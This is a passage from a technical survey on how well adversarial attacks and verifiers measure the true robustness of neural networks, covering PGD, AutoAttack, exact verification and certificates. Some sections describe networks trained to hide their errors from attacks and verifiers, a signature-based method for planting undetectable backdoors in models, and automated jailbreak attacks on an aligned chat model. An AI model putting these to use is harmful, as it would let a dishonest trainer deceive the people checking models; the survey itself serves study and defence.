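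Zhou and colleagues built 26 small networks, each with two classes and between 10 and 75 input values. For each network, they chose ten inputs and gave each input a random perturbation near the limit of the budget. They then trained the network to misclassify these ten altered inputs and to withstand PGD everywhere else in the budget. These aims conflict because training against one perturbation can undo what the network has learned about another, so the team trained on the perturbations from the latest 300 rounds together.

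They then attacked each input with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. All 260 planted perturbations caused errors, but the attacks found no errors for 206 of those inputs. On these 206, accuracy under attack was 100%, although true robust accuracy was zero.

The planted errors lie extremely close to correctly classified points. In two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated the average L∞ distance from an error to the nearest correctly classified point at 0.00026 and 0.00073, with budgets of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The errors are also slight, because training required only a 0.01 lead for the wrong label's score, or a probability of about 50.25%. The loss at such a point is 0.698, barely above the 0.693 at the decision boundary. An attack can therefore miss an error even when no input within the budget has a very high loss.

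The team trained these networks to deceive PGD, so the results show that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in networks trained normally. They also show that a claimed proof needs checking, because three well-known verifiers wrongly declared some of the inputs safe. Two of them shared a software library that wrongly assumed that the windows of an averaging layer never overlap. The library's developers fixed the fault after seeing the test cases. On the convolutional ReLU networks without an averaging layer, none of the verifiers found more than 4% of the networks' errors within the 100-second time limit.

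The verification community has since adopted the idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of problems that each had a planted error, so a verifier that reported any of them as safe probably had a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) again used planted errors that PGD has difficulty finding, and added a residual network.

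### A test on text

Gradient search is harder on text. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no valid input lies halfway between two tokens. The gradient at one token therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of replacing that token with another.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tried two automated attacks on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. Neither succeeded in more than 8% of attempts. The model might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak, so the researchers tested the attacks on a task with known solutions. Using brute force on GPT-2, an early language model, they found short texts that made the model produce a particular, very unlikely next word. They then had each attack search for such a text of the same length.

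One attack solved 11% of these cases and the other solved 3%. When they could use ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%. Every case was one that brute force had already solved, so the failures came from the searches, not the model.

The contrast with images supports this. The same paper attacked several models that accept both pictures and text, and PGD on the picture made them produce the chosen harmful output every time. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the search could follow slopes that are missing in text. The percentages for GPT-2 describe only the two earlier text attacks, and much stronger automated ones appeared later in 2023. The low success rates of those earlier attacks made GPT-2 look robust when it was not.

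### Errors that no feasible search can find

A better algorithm could have avoided most of the failures described so far, but cryptography provides examples in which no practical algorithm would help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a hidden mechanism to any model. In such a scheme, anyone can check the signature on a message, but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce one.

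In a simplified version, the model treats the lowest bits of 512 chosen values in an image as a signature and the rest of the image as the message. The model gives a wrong answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves normally. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the signature affects about one value in 300, each by at most 1/255. Every photograph therefore has an adversarial example within an L∞ budget of 1/255, and the trainer can compute it immediately.

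Anyone else would have to forge a signature to produce the adversarial example. The gradient doesn't help, because the check gives only a yes or a no, and a nearly correct signature fails just as a random one does. An exact verifier would run out of time, because it too would have to forge a signature. Even knowing all the weights would not make the search feasible, because signature schemes remain secure when the checking procedure is public.

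The result assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the attacker has limited computing power, since unlimited computation would eventually find a valid signature. The input must also have room for a signature within the perturbation budget, as a photograph does; a list of ten coarse measurements may be too small. Finally, the result assumes that someone built the mechanism deliberately.

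In this simple version, an inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check, even without being able to trigger it. For some models that learn from random transformations of their inputs, the paper also describes a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. This method also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

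No theorem suggests that ordinary training produces anything similar, and PGD's success on ordinary networks suggests that their errors are usually much easier to find. But under these assumptions, no practical method can find the worst perturbation for every network. A correct certification method would at least never classify the backdoored model as robust at that budget.

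## Exact worst cases on small networks

An attack shows only that the true worst case is at least as bad as the input it found. On a small network, an exact verifier can compute the true worst case, so researchers can measure how far the attack fell short. Exact verification is possible because networks made of ReLU units are piecewise linear. For each combination of units being on or off, the network is a linear function of its input, and linear problems can be solved exactly.

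### Turning a network into linear constraints

The one-dimensional model in the previous section has a single ReLU unit and the margin 0.3 − 0.2δ − 2·max(0, −δ − 0.5), where δ can be anything from −1 to 1. Gradient search from the original input ended at δ = 1, with the answer still correct. A verifier considers the unit's two states in turn:

- If the unit is off, δ is at least −0.5 and the margin is 0.3 − 0.2δ. Its lowest value is 0.1, so this part of the budget contains no error.
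- If the unit is on, δ is at most −0.5 and the margin is 1.3 + 1.8δ. It falls below zero at δ = −0.72 and reaches its lowest value, −0.5, at δ = −1.

The worst case is therefore at δ = −1, and the nearest error is 0.72 away.

A larger network has far too many combinations to write out, so the verifier passes them to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, set up the problem as follows. Take a unit with input x and output y = max(0, x), and suppose that x stays between l and u for every perturbation within the budget. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off, and if l is at least zero, it is always on. In both cases it is linear. Otherwise the unit is uncertain, and it gets an on/off variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four linear constraints:

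y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

When a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and when a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The weighted sums between layers, an L∞ budget, and the condition that a wrong label scores higher than the correct one are also linear, so the whole problem is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver can search for any input that meets all the constraints, or for the one with the smallest perturbation.

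The solver can avoid trying every combination, usually by using branch and bound, which first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is quick to solve, and its lowest margin is never above the true lowest margin. If the lowest relaxed margin is positive, no error exists. Otherwise, the solver picks an uncertain unit and repeats the procedure on two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off, dropping any branch whose lowest relaxed margin is positive.

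Suppose two units both output max(0, δ), with δ again between −1 and 1, and the margin is 0.2 plus the first output minus the second. The two outputs are always equal, so the margin is always 0.2, but the relaxed problem allows them to differ. At δ = 0 it allows the first to be 0 and the second 0.5, which gives a bound of −0.3, too low to rule out an error. Once the solver branches on the first unit, δ cannot change sign within a branch, so the second unit's state is fixed too. The margin is then 0.2 in both branches, which proves that there is no error.

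### What makes the search slow

With n uncertain units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within an L∞ budget is NP-complete. A proposed example can be checked by running the model on it once, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that there is no such method.

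The proof uses the ability of ReLU units to compute logical operations. If p and q are each 0 or 1, then "not p" is 1 − p, and "p or q" is 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q). A network can therefore compute whether its inputs satisfy a logical formula and change its output if they do. Finding an adversarial example for that network means finding values that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem. The theorem concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained ones may be much easier.

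How much easier depends mainly on the number of uncertain units. Tjeng and colleagues tested several MNIST networks with a budget of 0.1:

| Network | ReLU units | Uncertain units, on average | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
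| One hidden layer, trained for provable robustness by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 units took longer to verify than the one with 48,064. On the first network, the verifier settled more than 95% of images without branching.

Most of the gain comes from tight bounds l and u. The verifier starts with interval arithmetic, which adds up the extremes of a unit's inputs, and uses a slower, more precise method only for units whose state is still uncertain. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated these bounds for all possible images instead of only those within the budget, the average time on the first network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

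Changing the network also makes verification easier. In the 500-unit network, setting the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero cut the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time from 16% to 3%, while ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Exact results are therefore easiest to get for networks designed to be easy to verify, which may not be typical of networks in general.

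### How much too long the distances are

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how close the Carlini-Wagner attack comes to the nearest error. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97%. They attacked each of ten images towards all nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases for each norm. Starting from the distance that the attack found, they used the verifier Reluplex to check whether the same wrong label could be reached within a smaller distance, and narrowed the range until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. They did the same for a copy of the network trained on PGD examples.

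Under L∞, the true minimum was on average 11.6% shorter than the attack's distance on both networks. But in many cases it was 30% or 40% shorter, so the attack's perturbation was 43% to 67% too long. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it tended to do badly for others on the same image. For example, for one image of a nine on the PGD-trained network, the true minima were between 21% and 47% shorter than the attack's distances.

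These averages cover only the runs that finished. Under L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the PGD-trained one. Under L1, it finished 6 on the ordinary network and 64 on the PGD-trained one, partly because measuring that norm adds a ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack also found closer errors in the finished cases, at an average distance of 0.042, compared with about 0.078 in the others (calculated from the reported averages). The 11.6% therefore mainly describes cases with a nearby error, and the gap for the rest is unknown.

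Carlini and colleagues found that the worst failures came from gradient descent starting off in the wrong direction. When it started a small step from the original image towards the true nearest error, it found that error. They still read the averages as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that first-order attacks are "universal", and the averages do suggest that such attacks usually come close. But Mądry and colleagues had relied on random starts to look for better maxima, and Carlini and colleagues found that random steps did not help much in finding the missed errors, even on this tiny network.

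Exact distances also show whether a defence moves errors farther away or only hides them from an attack, which attacks alone cannot show. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, PGD training increased the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, so it had moved the errors farther away on average. In 7 of those cases, though, the nearest error was closer after training.

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison in 2023, using about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks for each dataset. They ran six gradient-based attacks and a random-noise search on every image and kept the smallest perturbation they found, measured in L∞, that caused any wrong label. They computed the true minimum with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier.

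The attacks' distances were on average 4.1% too long on MNIST and 2.2% too long on CIFAR-10. Of the 18 settings, a PGD-trained MNIST network had the largest excess, at 8.8%. On CIFAR-10, 98% of the distances were within 1/255 of the true value, or one brightness level in an ordinary image file, compared with 80% on MNIST.

Two differences in method probably explain why these gaps are smaller than the 11.6% of 2017. Marro and Lombardi kept the best result from several attacks, so one attack could make up for another's failure. They also accepted any wrong label, so missing the nearest error for one label didn't matter if another label had a closer one. Giving the attacks more computing time made little difference. A faster set of attacks, which ran in about eight hours on one desktop computer, gave average excesses of 4.7% and 2.0%.

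The exact distances took far more computation to find. The whole experiment used about 45,000 core-hours, and the team spent around four months looking for networks that were accurate enough but that the verifier could still handle. The largest network had about 80,000 weights, and the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases the verifier could not fully solve, which averaged 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and exceeded 40% for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. If the attacks did worse on those images, the reported averages are too favourable to them.

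### Errors that PGD missed within a budget

Overestimating the distance by 4% changes robust accuracy only if the true minimum is just inside the budget and the attack's result is just outside it. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST by comparing the error rate found by PGD with the exact error rate. They tested four networks with the small convolutional architecture from the first row of the table above, each trained for provable robustness at a different L∞ budget. The verifier reached a definite result for every test image on all four networks.

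| Budget | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong under the worst perturbation | Attackable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column leaves out the images that the network gets wrong without any attack, because no perturbation is needed to cause those errors. At a budget of 0.4, the network misclassified 2,613 of the 10,000 test images without an attack. Another 2,285 had an adversarial example within the budget, and PGD found one for only 1,309 of them. Comparing the total error rates, 39% under PGD and 49% in the exact worst case, makes PGD look much better than it was. Each row also describes a separate network, so the rise in misses may be partly an effect of training.

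PGD almost always succeeded when the nearest error was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget, ε. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the region from which PGD can reach an error. When the nearest error is almost at the limit, errors usually take up less of the permitted space, perhaps only a small part of it, so a random start is less likely to lead to one.

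In the one-dimensional model, a random start succeeds if it lands below −0.5. That happens 25% of the time with a budget of 1, but only 17% with a budget of 0.75, just above the minimum distortion of 0.72. The decline can be much steeper for an image with many pixels. Tjeng and colleagues used a single random start for each image in this analysis, so repeated runs would probably have found some of the errors it missed. They also pointed out that someone could make a network look robust by training it to have its errors near the limit of the budget. Zhou and colleagues later did this when they planted errors to test verifiers.

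When the verifier runs out of time, the share of attackable images that PGD misses can be very uncertain. At a budget of 0.1, the PGD-trained network with the same architecture misclassified 0.96% of images without an attack and 4.10% under PGD. The verifier raised the known error rate to 4.21% but could not rule out a rate as high as 7.21%. PGD may therefore have missed anywhere from 3% to half of the attackable images.

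### Attacks that use a verifier

A verifier can also improve on an attack's result without finding the exact answer. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, tested this on three MNIST networks with between 512 and 1,536 ReLU units. Their method starts from a relaxed problem, where a unit's output need not equal max(0, x), and adds up how far all the outputs are from that value. It then switches units between "on" and "off" at random, favouring switches that lower the total. If the total reaches zero, the solution is a real adversarial example.

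For each of 40 images per network, they ran AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, at different budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeded. The verifier then looked for an error with the same wrong label at a budget 2% smaller, and they kept reducing the budget until the verifier either proved that no error remained or ran for 30 minutes. This shortened the distance in 53% of the 120 cases, by a median of 22% and at most 58%. In the 58% case, AutoAttack's distance was 2.4 times the verifier's. When they started from the Carlini-Wagner attack instead, the verifier shortened 85% of the distances, but by a median of only 6% and at most 14%.

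The difference probably arises because the Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to minimise the perturbation, while AutoAttack only searches for an error within a given budget. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack inside a binary search, which moves to larger budgets whenever the attack fails, so a single failure at a budget where an error exists can make the final distance too large. The true gaps may be larger than these figures for both attacks, because the verifier sometimes ran out of time and did not look for nearer errors with other labels.

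Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, turned branch and bound into an attack. A verifier has to rule out every branch, but an attack needs only one that contains an error, so their method goes deep into the branches with the lowest bounds. It also collects altered images that are nearly misclassified and compares which units are on in each. It fixes a unit's state where most of these images agree and leaves the other units' states to the solver. Because the method searches over combinations of units instead of pixels, a misleading gradient does not stop it.

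They used this attack only on images that the other methods had left unresolved. First they ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, on all 10,000 test images. Then they tried to prove the remaining images safe. The table shows five of their eight networks. The last column gives a range for the share of all attackable images that the first group of attacks could have missed.

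| Network and L∞ budget | Found by the first attacks | Neither attacked nor proved safe | Then found by branch and bound | Share missed by the first attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 1.3–2.9% |
| MNIST B, 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 1.4–21% |
| CIFAR-10 F, 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 | 0.6–22% |
| CIFAR-10 G, 2/255 | 1,071 | 0 | not needed | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 H, 8/255 | 463 | 1 | not run | 0–0.2% |

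On MNIST A, 500 restarts and a standard ensemble missed at least 20 errors. Six further attacks did little better on the 47 undecided images. The most successful, a random search that uses no gradients, found four errors.

The last two rows can be compared directly with the earlier results, because Tjeng and colleagues tested the same two CIFAR-10 networks. Their PGD attack found errors for about 909 images on network G and 359 on network H, so it missed 15% and at least 22% of the attackable images. By 2022, the stronger attacks missed none on G and at most one on H. Gradient search with more restarts and better settings could therefore find most of what PGD had missed on these networks. The same may be true of the 43% on MNIST, but nobody has shown it.

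Verifiers could decide nearly every image for networks G and H because those networks were trained for provable robustness. The other six were trained on adversarial examples, and for most of them the verifiers left hundreds of images undecided. Zhang and colleagues' attack found few new errors among the undecided images, so most of those images may be safe, or the remaining errors may be even harder to find.

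### Exact verification in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, but exact answers still come from small networks. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) tested a verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that checks several images together if they switch on similar units. This cut the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain units. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the exact worst-case error as intractable, uses PGD's success rate instead, and reports images that are neither provably safe nor misclassified under PGD. For larger models, researchers mostly have to rely on looser certificates.

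Exact minimum distances can also be found for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. *FocusBranch* (2026) measures a perturbation by the number of pixels it alters. For some images, it proves that no change to a given number of pixels causes an error and finds an error that needs just one more pixel, so that larger number is the exact minimum distortion.

An exact answer applies only to the calculation that the verifier analysed, so a proof about a network in one arithmetic does not automatically hold when the same weights run on different hardware. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on how many digits they keep and in what order they add. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this with altered copies of an MNIST network trained for a budget of 0.1, which Tjeng and colleagues had also used. One copy classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic,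 the same as the original, but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Leading verifiers failed to cover all the ways such networks can behave once deployed. These networks were built to deceive, so they are not evidence that rounding often matters in practice.

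## Estimates of the gap on large networks

Exact verifiers rarely finish on networks with millions of weights, so researchers can only bound the true robust accuracy of these networks. The upper bound is the share of images that survive the best attack, and the lower bound is the share proved robust. If attacks break 40 of 100 images and proofs cover 45 of the others, the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, because the remaining 15 images may or may not be robust.

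### AutoAttack

By 2020, so many published defences had failed under stronger attacks that their robustness figures were hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning for each model:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
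- Auto-PGD on a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, again towards nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

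Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. It checks progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point it has found.

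The DLR loss avoids a weakness of cross-entropy. If z is the correct label's score, it equals

−(z − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Suppose the correct label scores 10 and the other two labels score 6 and 2. The DLR loss is −0.5 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.018. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the network's answer nor the DLR loss, but the cross-entropy loss falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero along with its gradient. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of the defence's input gradient was zero, and PGD became effective only when they divided the scores by a constant.

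On 43 models with L∞ defences, the most successful setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.8%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with DLR loss, so changing the loss lowered accuracy much more than adapting the step size.

Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one or two of the models, and more than 10% lower for 13. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

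### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models in July 2026. The newest was from 2024, and the leaders in all four categories used MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes a trained network's internal features sparser.

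| Dataset and budget | Leader's accuracy without an attack | Leader's accuracy under AutoAttack | Average of all models under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy under L∞ is at most 75.28%. Some defences may also score well on a fixed test because they happen to suit it. *RobustBench* explains that the organisers therefore welcome results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

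### The best distance that any attack finds

AutoAttack doesn't show how many errors it has missed, so Scionis and colleagues combined many attacks into a reference for comparison. They attacked 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models, using 1,000 images per model and norm. For each norm, they used whichever of seven minimum-norm algorithms supported it. They ran each algorithm from the original image, from five random starting points if it allowed them, and towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels. Each run could make up to 1,000 queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model.

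For each image, they kept the smallest distance that any run had found. These distances trace a curve of robust accuracy against budget, which they call the attack frontier. They score an attack by the area under its own curve, up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero:

optimality index = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_frontier),

where A₀ is the area if no attack ever succeeded. Suppose the frontier distances for three images are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds 1.5, 2 and 3. A₀ is 3, the frontier's area is 2 and the attack's area is 2.17, so the index is 83%. In practice the values are much higher. If the average frontier distance is a third of the largest, an index of 99.5% means that the attack's distances are on average about 1% longer than the frontier's.

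Running the whole pool on every new model would take many queries, so Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations of attacks that needed fewer. They started with no queries assigned and repeatedly gave more to whichever attack raised the average index most per extra query. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on the 13 others.

AutoAttack tests only whether it succeeds at one perturbation budget. To include it in the comparison, the researchers ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines, which adds some error. The table shows results for their ensembles at 12,000 queries per image. The averages for AutoAttack come from its per-model values.

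| Norm | AutoAttack's average index | Ensemble's average index | Models where the ensemble's index matched or beat AutoAttack's | Models where it did so in robust accuracy at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The largest difference was on an ImageNet model under L2, where AutoAttack had an index of 93.7% and the ensemble 98.4%. At the usual budget of 3.0, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified and the ensemble left 15.5%. Using AutoAttack alone would have overstated this model's robustness by at least 4.8 percentage points. Under L∞, the norm for which researchers have tuned attacks most, AutoAttack was often slightly ahead at the usual budget. On another ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 32.2% of the images correctly classified and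 the ensemble left 33.1%, so the ensemble missed some errors that AutoAttack found.

The frontier is the best result from one pool of attacks. An index of 100% means that no other attack in the pool did better, and adding a stronger attack would lower every other attack's index even if the models stayed the same. The frontier also favours the ensembles, because it consists of the attacks they draw on and leaves out AutoAttack. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients. On small MNIST networks, Wu and colleagues' verifier found shorter distances than AutoAttack in about half of cases. Scionis and colleagues ran no such check, so the distances on their frontier could also be too large.

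Scionis and colleagues also suggest a quick way to reject a new defence. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if an attack with few queries already puts the new model below an established one, further attacks on the new model cannot reverse the ranking. But a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve too, so the rejection is conclusive only for the attacks tried on both models.

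### When different attacks agree

On the eight CIFAR-10 models held out for testing, AutoAttack and the 12,000-query ensemble differed by at most half a point under L∞. This agreement makes several ordinary failures unlikely, including a badly chosen step size and a loss that rounds to zero. Square Attack uses no gradient, so its agreement with the other attacks is also evidence against gradient masking. However, the ensemble and AutoAttack both rely on versions of Auto-PGD, so they are not independent.

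Independence matters because two attacks can agree by missing the same adversarial examples, not only by finding them all. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose 1,000 images have an adversarial example within the budget, and each of two attacks succeeds on 900 of them. If the attacks fail independently, both succeed on about 810 images, and the ecologists' formula gives the correct total, 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000.

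If both attacks tend to fail on the same difficult images, they may find 890 of the same images. The formula then gives 910, the number found by at least one attack, so the search looks complete even though 90 images are missing. Attacks that climb the loss from starting points near one another are likely to share failures. For example, PGD and AutoAttack both missed most of the errors that Zhou and colleagues planted.

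### Why certificates fall short

Many certificates come from the relaxed problem with which branch and bound begins, solved without any branching. Suppose the input x of a ReLU unit can range from l, which is below zero, to u, which is above it. The relaxation lets the unit's output y take any value that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe a triangle with the real ReLU function as its two lower sides. The true output at x = 0 is 0, but if l is −1 and u is 1, the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. The relaxation also lets each unit take a false value independently of the others, as with the two identical units in the previous section. The errors build up in a deep network because false outputs in one layer widen the range from l to u in the next, and a wider range gives a larger triangle.

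Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, examined how much such proofs could improve. They derived the best bound available to any method that relaxes each layer separately, and used more than 22 CPU-years to compute it for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. This bound was only slightly better than the one from an existing method that needs much less computation. The distances PGD found were still 1.5 to 5 times the certified distances.

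The true minimum distortion could lie anywhere between the certified bound and the distance the attack found. But on the small networks with exact answers, the attacks' distances were on average only about 2% to 13% longer than the true minimum. If the large networks are similar, most of the gap comes from the certificates. Salman and colleagues also had some exact error rates, and their best relaxed bound did not come much closer to those either.

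Under L2, the usual method is looser still. It encloses all perturbations of length ρ in a box that lets every value move by ρ at once. With n values, the corners of this box are √n times as far from its center as those perturbations. For example, if 100 ReLU units each have their own input, and the inputs together move an L2 distance of at most 1 from zero, the sum of the outputs can reach 10, when every input rises by 0.1, but the usual method gives a bound of 55.

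*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives exactly 10 in this example. The method borrows from semidefinite programming, a kind of relaxation that tracks how units vary together. Full semidefinite relaxations are impractical beyond about 10,000 units, but SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer to the usual method.

The SDP-CROWN paper tested its verifier on networks trained to limit how fast their output can change, using 200 images for each. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, which had 2.47 million weights, the PGD attack with an L2 budget of 8/255 left 72.5% of the images correctly classified. An older verifier proved 2.5% of the images safe, and SDP-CROWN proved 63.5%. With the same network and attack, the share of images that PGD did not break but the verifier could not prove safe therefore fell from 70% to 9%.

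On a small MNIST network, PGD left 54% of 200 images correctly classified. SDP-CROWN proved only 32.5% of the images robust, but a slower method, a full semidefinite relaxation, proved 53%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at most two images, and nearly all of the gap between PGD and SDP-CROWN came from SDP-CROWN's loose bounds.

Researchers can also combine proofs from different verifiers, since each image needs only one valid proof. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, one verifier alone proved 22% of the images safe in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first raised this to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. PGD found no adversarial example for 48% of the images, so 12% were neither proved safe nor successfully attacked.

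### Attack and certificate on the same network

The gap is smallest for networks trained to be provable. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a "student" network with the help of a "teacher" of the same architecture that has learned from PGD examples. The training loss is

(1 − α) · (difference between the student's answer under attack and the teacher's answer on the original image) + α · (upper bound on the student's worst-case loss).

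Interval arithmetic gives the upper bound. Lowering α on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, raised accuracy both with and without an attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a similar method that matches the two networks' internal features instead of their outputs.

Both studies tested each student with AutoAttack and with a branch-and-bound verifier that stops after a time limit. The first five rows of the table come from Melis and colleagues. The last row comes from De Palma and is an average over repeated training runs. The final column gives the largest share of attackable images that AutoAttack could have missed, calculated from the other three columns.

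| Dataset and L∞ budget | Correct without an attack | Correct under AutoAttack | Proved safe | Largest share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 25% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 29% |

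On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, AutoAttack overestimated one network's robust accuracy by at most 0.85 points. This is good evidence that a standard attack can very closely estimate the robust accuracy of a network too large for the early exact verifiers. However, making the network's robustness provable reduced its ordinary accuracy to almost 20 points below its teacher's.

All but one of the teachers did better under attack than their students, but the verifiers could prove almost nothing about most of the teachers. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher for the 2/255 budget kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, proved only 1.2% of the first 500 images safe. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures. For the corresponding teacher in the other study, Melis and colleagues spent up to 1,000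 seconds on each of ten images and proved none safe.

The RobustBench leaders also get their robustness from adversarial training and are much larger, so the range for them is probably just as wide. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from a network with a specialised architecture. The leader's 75.28% under AutoAttack comes from a different network, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the gap.

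### Networks without a defence

Attacks on ordinary networks succeed on nearly every image, so the measured robust accuracy must be close to the true value. Melis and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to imitate its teacher on unaltered images only. It classified 81.32% of the test set correctly, but only 0.52% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Even a perfect attack could therefore lower the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.52 percentage points.

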